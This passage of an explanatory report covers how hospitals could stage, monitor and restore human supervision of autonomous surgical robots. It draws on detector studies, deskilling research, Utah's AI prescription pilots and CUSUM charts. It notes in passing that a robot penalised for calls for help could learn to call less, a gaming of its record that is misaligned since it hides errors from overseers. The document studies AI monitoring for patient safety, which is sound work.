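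A surgeon may also lose track of what is happening in the room. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* surveyed 152 specialists and trainees in gynaecological cancer, and 32% agreed that robotic surgery had reduced their awareness during operations, compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. Those who did more robotic operations were less likely to agree. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* explains that a surgeon at a console can't clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the team. It adds that bedside staff may disengage when the surgeon controls more of the instruments and leaves them less to do. If the surgeon is on call, only those staff could notice an error that the robot doesn't report.

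These surgeons were steering the robot themselves. A surgeon who only watches has more attention for the rest of the room but less reason to follow every movement the robot makes, and it is hard to guess which difference matters more.

### Why the catch rate may fall as the robot improves

Complacency is one reason to expect surgeons to catch a smaller share of a better robot's errors. Another reason, which applies even to a surgeon whose attention never wavers, is that engineers tend to fix the obvious errors first, and those are the errors surgeons catch.

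Suppose a robot makes 20 obvious and 10 subtle serious errors in 1,000 operations. The surgeon catches 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. An update then removes 18 of the obvious errors:

| Per 1,000 operations | Errors before | Caught before | Errors after | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 14 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| All serious errors | 30 | 15 (50%) | 12 | 2.4 (20%) |

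The catch rate falls from 50% to 20% even though the surgeon is as good as before. Patients are still better off because uncaught errors fall from 15 to 9.6. But if the surgeon's mistaken interventions still harm 3 patients in 1,000, supervision now causes slightly more harm than it prevents, so the break-even condition for the surgeon to stop supervising is met.

A hospital that measured what share of the robot's errors its surgeons caught with an old version of the software can't assume the same figure for a new one. It might also do better to change what the surgeon checks than to end supervision. If most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong duct, the surgeon could prevent more harm by checking the plan for a minute than by watching the instruments for an hour.

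### When the supervisor makes things worse

The doctors reading knee scans made the results worse by wrongly overruling the AI. A surgeon can make the opposite mistake by dropping a correct opinion because the machine's output contradicts it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people reading X-rays, who gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and answered again. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, some of them gave up a correct answer, and accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

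Surgeons seem prone to this as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons judged the answers of five language models to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons withdrew their approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in 2.59%, so they had accepted bad reasoning about three times as often as they had rejected good reasoning. They were judging written advice, which they could reread, whereas a surgeon checking a clip position on a screen while the patient is under anesthesia has less time to question it.

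Step approval is especially prone to this, because the surgeon usually sees the robot's proposal before forming an opinion. The surgeon could instead mark where the clip should go before seeing the robot's mark, then compare the two. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that reviewers can count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one, as well as how often they corrected a mistake. The extra marking would slow the operation slightly, so it may be worth doing only for steps that the robot can't undo.

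### What practice an on-call surgeon needs

A surgeon who no longer does an operation may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the large bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points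 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This looks like a rapid loss of skill in doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience, but it could have other causes. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and freed capacity for other patients. Doctors in a hurry find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

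In a later letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, and suggested regular "AI-off" practice and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters, calling their study hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials.

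One such trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible, but a fall as large as the Polish one (adjusted odds ratio 0.69) looks unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on and, after adjustment, returned to roughly their old level once it was off.

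The Norwegian study is the stronger of the two because it was planned in advance and compared each doctor with themselves, though the phases always came in the same order. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* is a three-year study at a single centre. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its result reassuring.

All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies. An on-call surgeon might stop clipping ducts altogether, which is a much bigger change. Suppose a hospital removes 400 gallbladders a year with a robot that needs help in 3% of them, and six surgeons share the on-call work. Each surgeon would get an average of two calls a year, both likely to be difficult. Two difficult cases a year would be a poor way to learn the operation and not a much better way to stay good at it.

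If the surgeons did one operation in five themselves, each would do about 13 ordinary ones a year. When the robot is better than they are, this leads to more errors. With serious error rates of 4% for surgeons and 3% for the robot, the 80 operations would add slightly less than one serious error a year. Training on simulators avoids these extra errors and can also include emergencies that even a busy surgeon rarely sees, such as a bleeding artery in a surgical field full of blood.

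No one has established how many operations are enough. Regularly testing each on-call surgeon on the whole rescue, including taking over halfway through somebody else's operation, seems safer than counting cases. A surgeon who fails the test should do more operations before going back on call.

### How a robot can detect its own failures

The simplest safeguards are fixed limits that stop the robot if it pulls harder than a set force or if the blade leaves a marked region. Engineers can test these limits thoroughly, but a robot may cut the wrong duct without exceeding any of them.

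Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the robot is. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of the same network from different random starting points. Each copy proposed the next movement for reshaping a piece of tissue. The copies should agree when the task resembles the training examples and may disagree when it doesn't. The amount of disagreement was a poor guide to failure. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better one, because disagreement usually fell further when the robot was going to succeed.

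The team tested this on 40 pieces of chicken and beef, including deliberately awkward cases. When the software detected trouble, a person took over and finished by remote control. When the software used the disagreement about position to detect trouble, the robot and the person together succeeded in 95% of trials. The robot alone would have succeeded in 47.5%.

Anomaly detection instead learns what a successful operation looks like and raises an alarm when the images depart from it. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on successful demonstrations of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. During a task, the software scores how unusual the latest image is, given the images just before it and the movements the robot was told to make.

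For each task, the team set the alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like those 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the highest and sets off a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee no longer holds if the next patient's tissue looks different from the tissue in the 19 runs.

### Missed failures, false alarms and warning time

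A detector's missed-failure rate is the share of failed operations in which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful operations in which it raises one. Warning time is the time from the alarm until harm can no longer be prevented.

| Detector | Failures missed | False alarms | When it raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, position only | 2 of 21 | 4 of 19 | After the first movement |
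| Thompson and colleagues, position and rotation | 1 of 21 | 9 of 19 | After the first movement |
| Huang and colleagues, camera on the robot's wrist | 14 of 320 | 2 of 80 | On average 0.98 seconds after the failure begins |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | 172 of 320 | 0 of 80 | Slightly sooner than the wrist camera on failures that both caught |

Thompson and colleagues argue that a false alarm can also injure someone, because it takes the surgeon away from another patient. They want to minimise:

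missed failures + q × false alarms

where q is the chance that a needless call leads to a failure elsewhere. With position only, this is 2 + 4q, and with both measures it is 1 + 9q. The more sensitive detector is better if q is below 20%. It would also have called for help in 29 of the 40 trials, which is hardly stepping back.

The wrist-camera detector raises far fewer false alarms, but even its rate may be too high for a robot that seldom fails. If it performed equally well on a robot that made serious errors in 0.4% of operations, then in 1,000 operations it would catch an average of 3.8 of the 4 errors and raise about 25 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight would be real, and surgeons repeatedly called to the operating room for nothing may start to respond more slowly.

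The alarm's delay of about a second is short enough for a dropped needle but too long for a blade moving beside the bile duct. The delay also varied widely. Blood on the camera triggered an alarm within a tenth of a second, whereas a needle badly placed at the start took an average of 3.4 seconds to trigger one.

The camera's position also mattered. With the fixed camera, the software missed more than half of the failures. A surgeon's usual keyhole camera differs from both cameras tested, so nobody knows how well the software would work with it. The tests also used simulated scenes and artificial tissue, and the team caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose. The software missed 1.3% of these deliberate failures but 12.2% of the 90 that arose naturally.

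### Failures that the robot does not notice

A robot can't call for help with an error it hasn't detected. Huang and colleagues let a needle slip in the robot's grip 20 times, which is reasonably close to how a clip would slip. A detector adapted from Thompson and colleagues' method, which relied on disagreement between networks, missed all 20 slips. The wrist-camera detector caught them all, because the needle moved in a way that didn't follow from the robot's commands.

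But 9 of the 14 failures that the wrist-camera detector missed were misalignments, in which the robot moved the ring or tube to a spot slightly off target. Each movement can look normal when only the destination is wrong. Mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it is this kind of failure, so the most important error in gallbladder surgery may be one of the hardest for a robot to report.

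*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots in general. In some failures, the robot's planned actions change erratically from moment to moment, which a statistical test can detect. In others, the robot steadily repeats actions that don't accomplish the task, so the researchers used a separate AI model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. They warn that the two categories may not cover every failure, and that their system detects failures as they happen but doesn't predict them.

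For an on-call surgeon, the catch rate depends on both kinds of failure. Suppose the robot reports 80% of its serious errors and the surgeon arrives in time for a quarter of those. Staff in the room notice a tenth of the unreported errors and can summon the surgeon in time for half of them. The catch rate is then:

80% × 25% + 20% × 10% × 50% = 21%

Even a robot that reported every error would raise this only to 25%. Getting the surgeon there sooner, or keeping the patient safe until the surgeon arrives, would help much more.

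### A safe way to wait

An industrial robot can usually stop where it is. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) tested a three-stage response on robots that reached for a door handle or placed an object. When something unexpected happened, the robot paused, then shifted its position slightly, and finally returned to a state from which it had usually succeeded. This increased the success rate in these cases.

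When a surgical robot needs help, the safe response depends on the step of the operation. Before the first clip, the robot can let go and withdraw. While it is pulling on the gallbladder, it should relax the tension, because the patient's breathing moves the tissue against a rigid arm. If it is pressing on a bleeding artery, it has to keep pressing, because withdrawing might be the worst thing it could do. The developer therefore needs to define a safe holding state for every step and show how long the patient can stay in it. If the patient can stay in it for ten minutes between clipping and cutting, a surgeon two minutes away is close enough. For an uncontrolled artery there may be no safe state, which is a good reason to keep the surgeon in the room for any step that could cut one.

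Huang and colleagues' software raises an alarm when it detects a failure but does nothing to recover, so someone would have to build the holding states and test them separately.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Researchers can test whether surgeons stop a robot's errors by planting errors in a simulator, where no patient can be hurt. Surgeons would supervise a simulated robot through ordinary gallbladder removals. Most would go well, but in a few the robot would put a clip on the wrong duct, let one slip, move the blade towards the main bile duct or cut an artery. The surgeons would know that errors were possible but not when to expect them.

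The simulator should also include harmless surprises, such as an unusual route to the duct. Otherwise a surgeon could get a perfect score by stopping the robot whenever it did something unexpected. The *PADA-AD Test*, a simulator test of drivers taking over from automated cars, gained more numerous and varied distractor scenarios after its first version was tried on six people. After a needless intervention, the surgeon should continue the simulated operation so that researchers can count any injuries that result.

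To learn why rescues fail, researchers can time the surgeon's reaction, the stop and the repair, as well as recording whether the patient was harmed. A surgeon who notices every slipped clip but takes 20 seconds to reach the controls needs a different console rather than more training in vigilance. To find out whether the surgeon understood the problem, researchers can freeze the screen and ask. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used this technique with 15 drivers, who took over a simulated car from a da Vinci console after true and false alarms.

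Each surgeon should supervise in three ways, in random order: watching continuously, approving each step, and waiting elsewhere for an alarm. While waiting, surgeons should do other work, as they would in a hospital. Comparing the share of the robot's errors caught in each arrangement gives an estimate of how much protection the patient loses with each reduction in supervision.

If surgeons caught about half of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 40% to 60%. A study should spread the errors over many surgeons, because testing five surgeons on 20 errors each would mostly measure how well those five catch errors.

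The hardest choice is how often to plant an error. If a real robot makes one serious error in 250 operations and each operation takes five minutes to watch, a surgeon would wait about 21 hours for each error, and collecting 100 errors would take over 2,000 hours. Planting an error in one operation in 25 cuts this to about 200 hours, but it keeps surgeons more alert than they would be in practice, so the test would probably overestimate the catch rate. Researchers could give one group an error in every 10 operations and another an error in every 50. If the second group catches a clearly smaller share of its errors, the real catch rate is likely to be lower still.

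The test could continue during real work, using a method from airport security. In the baggage study, one of the four on vigilance, researchers added simulated threats to the X-ray images that screeners were checking. A hospital could similarly ask a surgeon to approve a wrong clip position, with the robot locked so that it could not place the clip. Some surgeons would object to being deceived in the middle of an operation, and they may be right, because a surgeon who suspects that a warning is only a test might ignore a real one. If a hospital tries this, the screen should show that it was a test as soon as the surgeon answers.

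Any such test includes only the errors its designers thought of. The best source of realistic errors is the robot's record of interventions and near misses, and researchers should add each new kind of error in that record to the test.

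## Withdrawing supervision in stages and restoring it

Hospitals routinely withdraw supervision from trainee surgeons, who begin under close watch and, if all goes well, end up operating alone. The methods they use are an obvious model for a robot, but a robot differs from a trainee in ways that change how much evidence a hospital needs.

### How trainee surgeons earn independence

Training programmes split a specialty into tasks that a supervisor can observe and judge, which might include removing a gallbladder. Educators call these tasks entrustable professional activities. For each task, the supervisor decides how closely to supervise the trainee. *Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* describes a five-level scale as common, and *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training* applies one to German medical students.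 The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent for a robot.

| Level | Trainee | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but may not do the task | Silent testing (shadow deployment) |
| 2 | Does the task under direct supervision | Continuous watching |
| 3 | Does the task under indirect supervision | Step approval, or a surgeon on call |
| 4 | Does the task alone, with a senior doctor at a distance | Review afterwards |
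| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | None |

Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is at the patient's side. Under indirect supervision, the senior is elsewhere but checks the plan or comes when the trainee calls. In *Bridging the gap*, doctors described how they supervise first-year colleagues. They usually started at the bedside, on what some called a "short leash". Later they let the junior doctor see the patient alone, but only after telling them what to ask and look for. That is close to a surgeon approving a robot's plan without watching it work.

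Trainees earn independence task by task. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* found that 98% of graduating paediatric trainees were ready to care for newborns unsupervised, but only 53% were ready to manage behavioural and mental health problems. The supervisor also adjusts to the patient, which *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* describes as a series of mostly unspoken decisions about how far to trust the trainee. Elsey, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) note in *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* that completing a minimum number of procedures doesn't necessarily make a trainee competent, so counting operations can't replace the supervisor's judgment.

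A qualified surgeon who takes up a new operation goes through a shorter process. An experienced colleague, the proctor, attends the first few cases and then advises whether the surgeon can continue alone. Ten proctored cases without a serious error would, on their own, leave an upper bound of 26% on the surgeon's rate of serious errors. Hospitals accept so few cases because they already know a great deal about the surgeon from years of training and hundreds of related operations.

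### What carries over to a robot

A hospital should entrust a robot with one task at a time, as it does a trainee. A good record at clipping ducts is no evidence that the robot can free a gallbladder from the liver. The surgeon should also be free to supervise more closely than the rules require when a case looks difficult.

The proctor's short count of operations isn't enough for a robot, because nobody has the same background knowledge about it as about a surgeon. After ten good operations, a surgeon is unlikely to do something bizarre in the eleventh, but a robot might if light reflects off the liver in a way that its training examples never included. A trainee who nearly clips the wrong duct will usually be more careful afterwards, whereas a robot will repeat the mistake in the same conditions until engineers change its software.

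The biggest difference is that one software fault can affect every copy of the robot at once. Suppose a surgeon who does 100 operations a year picks up a bad habit that injures one patient in 200. The habit injures one patient every two years on average. If 500 robots each do 100 operations a year and share a fault that injures patients at the same rate, they injure 250 patients a year, or about five a week. A hospital with one robot would still see only about one injury every two years and might put it down to bad luck.

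Shared software also makes faults quicker to correct. If the hospitals pool their results, they can find the fault within weeks and fix every robot with a single correction, faster than anyone could correct 500 surgeons. Pooling therefore matters far more for robots than for trainees. So does starting with a few hospitals, because an undiscovered fault then reaches fewer patients.

### The IDEAL framework

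Surgical researchers have a standard sequence for introducing something new, first published in 2009 and called IDEAL after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual path for testing drugs suits surgery badly because results depend on the operator, developers keep changing the technique as they learn, and surgeons and patients may have preferences too strong to accept random assignment.

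*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and Khan, 2024) sets out an international panel's recommendations for applying the stages to robots. The purposes in the second column come from *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's recommendations for robots that contain AI.

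| Stage | Purpose in the original framework | For a robot containing AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the original starts at stage 1 | Test the AI separately, then in simulation |
| 1: Idea | Proof of concept in fewer than ten highly selected patients | First use in people |
| 2a: Development | Refinement in a few selected patients | Early clinical use, with standard reporting of how people and the AI worked together |
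| 2b: Exploration | Learning | Studies at several hospitals, which settle the patients and measures for a trial |
| 3: Assessment | Assessment | Randomised comparison with an appropriate control group |
| 4: Long-term study | Surveillance | Monitoring in everyday use |

Researchers have used parts of this sequence for surgeon-steered robots. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* covers stages 2a and 2b for gallbladder removal, from practice on cadavers and pilot operations to systematic recording of complications. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had reached only stages 0 to 2b, and that only Intuitive's had a full evaluation, after more than twenty years. It suggests that competition between manufacturers can lead hospitals to adopt a robot before anyone has finished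 testing it.

The number of cases does not reliably show which stage an AI has reached. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL for AI in imaging and image-guided brain surgery, points out that developers may have trained an algorithm on millions of past cases and still have no evidence from live use. It therefore separates tests on old records, silent tests on current patients and live use. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) adds that researchers will have to evaluate robots continuously as they become more autonomous.

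IDEAL was designed to evaluate an operation or a device, so a robot could pass every stage with a surgeon watching throughout. AquaBeam, the prostate robot, did well in a randomised trial under those conditions. A hospital that then removed the surgeon would be introducing something new, and it would be sensible to test it as such, first in a few selected patients and later in a randomised comparison with the supervised robot.

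### Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions

Utah has put a staged withdrawal of this kind into practice for a much less dangerous task. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported, the state allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the details:

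- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a human.

For the last stage, ABC News and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a monthly sample of 10%, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews.

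The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. After a severe adverse event, the AI stops working independently for a time and a doctor again reviews every case.

This seems reasonable for acne cream. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and it must turn away patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. A patient given the wrong cream can usually stop using it.

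The same numbers would be weak evidence that a surgical robot was safe. A robot that injured 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of completing 100 operations without a serious error. Even after 500 error-free operations, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 0.6%, which is above the 0.4% limit used earlier for gallbladder surgery. The 95% agreement rule would be even weaker, because it would allow five disagreements in 100 operations, and any of them might be about which duct to cut. Nolla had reported agreement above 96% before the pilot, so the AI already met that rule when the pilot began.

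Review afterwards also protects surgical patients much less than patients receiving prescriptions, because a doctor can change a wrong prescription found within a week, while a cut bile duct found in that time still has to be repaired. Utah's AI office uses similar reasoning to choose pilots. It is less willing to test a system when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

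An older Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Originally, a doctor had to approve the first 250 prescriptions in total, so the AI could have qualified to work unsupervised by renewing blood pressure pills and then renewed antidepressants without a doctor's approval. The state now requires 250 approvals within each group of drugs. A similar rule would be useful in surgery, where a robot could otherwise qualify on easy anatomy and then operate unsupervised on difficult anatomy.

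The original safeguards did not reassure Utah's medical board, which sent a letter in April 2026 strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

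### A staged plan for clipping the cystic duct

Here is how a group of hospitals might withdraw supervision from a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct. The numbers are illustrative, but they follow from the 0.4% limit and the earlier calculations. Serious errors include those that independent reviewers judge the surgeon to have prevented.

| Stage | Entry condition | Minimum cases | Rule for going back |
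|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent testing: the surgeon operates and the robot records its plan | The robot has passed bench and animal tests, and engineers have fixed the software version | 300 | One plan to clip or cut the wrong structure: return to the bench |
| 2. Continuous watching: the robot operates and the surgeon can stop it | No such plan in the 300 cases; the surgeons have passed a test with planted errors | 4,900 | A 13th serious error: return to stage 1 |
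| 3. Step approval: the surgeon approves each clip and the cut, but need not watch the movement | At most 12 serious errors in stage 2 | 4,900 | A 13th serious error: return to stage 2 |
| 4. On call: the surgeon is within two minutes | At most 12 serious errors in stage 3; the alarms and safe holding states have passed their tests | 15,600, plus 15,600 under continuous watching for comparison | The running error score crosses its limit: return to stage 2 |
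| 5. Audit: nobody is on call, and surgeons review a sample | The stage 4 trial shows an increase of less than 0.2 percentage points; on-call surgeons prevented serious harm in at most 3 of the 15,600 cases | No end point | The score crosses its limit, or reviews fall behind: return to stage 2 |

At each stage, the hospital should gather evidence about the check it will remove next. While surgeons watch continuously, they learn how often the robot slips. They will no longer see these slips once they only approve steps. During step approval, they learn how often the robot proposes something dangerous, provided they mark their own clip positions before seeing the robot's.

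Silent testing doesn't expose patients to risk from the robot, so researchers could continue it well beyond 300 operations. But it tests only the plan, because the robot never touches the tissue.

Stage 4 is a randomised trial whose comparison group returns to continuous watching instead of staying with step approval, so that small increases in the error rate don't add up across stages. If the hospitals compared each new stage only with the one before it and accepted an increase of 0.2 percentage points each time, three steps could raise the serious error rate from 0.4% to 1.0% even though every stage passed its test. The first few hundred on-call operations should take place in two or three hospitals, with every recording reviewed before the others join.

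Few robots would reach stage 5. If the robot called for help in 3% of the on-call operations, surgeons would answer about 470 calls, and the robot would qualify only if they prevented serious harm in no more than three of them. Even then, the upper bound on the added risk of serious harm from removing the surgeons would be about 0.05%, or one patient in 2,000. For this task, stopping at stage 4 makes more sense anyway, because a surgeon has to be nearby to do the rest of the operation.

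The whole plan requires about 41,300 operations. Fifty hospitals that each remove 400 gallbladders a year would need a little over two years to complete them, even if every patient was eligible, and the manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged during that time. If an update changed how the robot recognises ducts, the robot would have to return to silent testing, although engineers might be able to justify requiring fewer operations after that.

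That is a long wait, and a developer might reasonably prefer to advance one group of patients at a time. Patients with easy anatomy could reach stage 4 while those with difficult anatomy remain at stage 2, if each group has its own count.

Hospitals should treat a surgical robot's justified call for help as a success. Utah's AI office takes this view and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing when its AI refers fewer cases to humans. If calls counted against a robot, the easiest way to improve its record would be to make it call for help less readily.

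### A running score of failures

The rules for restoring supervision need a way to tell real deterioration from bad luck, preferably without waiting for an annual report. The usual tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a running score that rises after every failure and falls slightly after every success. The hospital acts when the score crosses a limit.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formula:

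new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

The weights depend on an acceptable failure rate and the smallest unacceptable one. Suppose that 1% is acceptable and 2% is not:

- After a failure: ln(0.02 / 0.01) = +0.693
- After a success: ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.010 (−0.01015 before rounding)

Each result's weight is the logarithm of its probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the good one. A failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln 2. A success is only slightly less likely, so it subtracts so little that about 68 successes are needed to cancel one failure. At a 1% error rate, there are 99 successes for each failure on average, so the score tends to fall to zero and stay near it, but at 2% there are only 49, so the score climbs.

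Here is a short run of cases:

| Operations | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 30 successes | 0 |
| 31 | Failure | 0.693 |
| 32–51 | 20 successes | 0.490 |
| 52 | Failure | 1.183 |
| 53–92 | 40 successes | 0.777 |
| 93 | Failure | 1.470 |

The limit is 3, so this robot keeps its current level of supervision. Two more failures in the next ten operations would raise the score to about 2.8, and a third would take it over the limit.

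The floor at zero prevents a long run of successes from hiding a new fault. Without it, 5,000 successes would lower the score to about −51, and raising it back to zero would take more than 70 failures.

Choosing the limit means balancing false alarms against delay, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains. A standard approximation gives these averages for the 1% and 2% rates:

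| Limit | Operations until a false alarm, at a 1% error rate | Operations until a true alarm, at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900 | 340 |
| 3 | 6,700 | 580 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 830 |

At 100 operations a week, a limit of 3 would detect the doubled rate in about six weeks. By then the robot would have made about 12 serious errors, six more than at the acceptable rate.

Detection is much slower when errors are rarer. For the cystic duct plan, the hospitals want to tell a rate of 0.4% from 0.8%. With a limit of 4, that takes about 2,100 operations on average. One hospital doing 400 a year would need more than five years, while 50 such hospitals pooling their results would need less than six weeks. The hospitals therefore need a shared chart to find software faults. Each hospital should also keep its own chart for local problems, such as a badly positioned camera, but it can't rely on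 that chart to find them quickly.

The chart can also allow for the patient's risk. Suppose again that the aim is to detect a doubling. A failure adds 0.69 for a patient whose expected risk is 0.2% and 0.64 for one whose risk is 5%. A success subtracts only 0.002 for the first patient but 0.049 for the second, because getting a high-risk patient through safely is better evidence that the robot is working well. According to *Debate*, an article on how to monitor surgeons, the risk-adjusted chart is close to optimal for detecting the change it was designed for.

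A monitoring chart has to be designed for the question it is meant to answer. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* plotted the operating times of surgeons early in their careers on two kinds of CUSUM chart. One surgeon never crossed the limit on the classical chart but crossed the new chart's limit four times, starting at the 52nd procedure.

A CUSUM chart is only as accurate as the reports it is based on. Once the surgeon who would have seen every slipped clip stops watching, some errors will go unrecorded, and the score may fall just because fewer people are looking. Some injuries also appear late. The hospitals should therefore plot near misses from the recordings on a separate chart with its own rates, and contact every patient after a month.

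### How little an audit finds

Suppose a hospital does 100 robotic operations a week, the robot makes a serious error in 1% of them, and surgeons review a random 5% of the recordings.

- Errors each week: 100 × 1% = 1
- Errors that the reviewers see each week: 5 × 1% = 0.05
- Average wait for the first one: 1 / 0.05 = 20 weeks

By the time reviewers see their first error, about 20 have occurred. Reviewers have a 37% chance of finding nothing in the first 20 weeks, and a 5% chance of finding nothing in the first 60. These figures assume that they recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the average wait is 40 weeks.

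One error doesn't show that the error rate has changed. Suppose the rate of serious errors doubled from 1% to 2%, and the hospital audited five of its 100 operations a week and plotted only those on its CUSUM chart, with a limit of 3. The alarm would come after an average of 580 audited operations, which would take 116 weeks. By then the robot would have made about 232 serious errors, instead of the 116 expected at the old rate. If the hospital had reviewed every operation, the alarm would have come after about six weeks and six extra errors.

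Reviewers can do much better by choosing some of the recordings deliberately. They could watch every operation in which an alarm sounded, the robot replaced a clip, the task took unusually long or the patient came back to hospital. Suppose this flags 10 of the 100 operations each week and those 10 include 70% of the serious errors. Reviewers would then first see a serious error after about ten days on average, although they would watch twice as many recordings as before.

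They would still need the random sample to find unflagged errors. With five random reviews a week among the other 90 operations, it would take about 60 weeks to find the first such error, and about 18 would have occurred by then. Some of the patients affected would have been harmed without anyone connecting the harm to the robot. Software that checks every recording could find errors sooner, but if it learned from the same examples as the robot, it may misidentify the same ducts.

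### Restoring supervision

Utah's rule that one severe adverse event brings back full review works because acne cream should almost never cause one. But if the 50 hospitals do about 385 operations a week at an acceptable error rate of 0.4%, they should expect one or two serious errors every week. A rule that restored supervision after each error would never let it end, even for a robot safer than surgeons.

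The hospitals could instead separate familiar errors from new ones. Reviewers would add an error to the chart if they had seen and counted that kind before, such as a clip slipping in a familiar way. A single new error, such as the robot cutting before it has placed all the clips, would bring back continuous watching everywhere until engineers can explain it. So would an error that could recur in the next patient for the same reason.

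How widely to restore supervision depends on the cause of the problem. If the cause is a dirty camera or poorly trained staff, only the affected hospital needs to restore it. A software fault affects every hospital, so they all do. When the cause is unclear, it is safer to assume that the software is at fault, because wrongly blaming it would waste some of the surgeons' time, whereas wrongly ruling it out could injure patients in 50 hospitals.

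The decision should follow a written rule, and the person who applies it should have no financial interest in the robot. Guzman and colleagues go further and recommend automatic shutdown triggers for autonomous systems. For a surgical robot, the trigger should prevent the next operation from starting, because a shutdown during surgery could leave a bleeding patient with nobody ready to take over.

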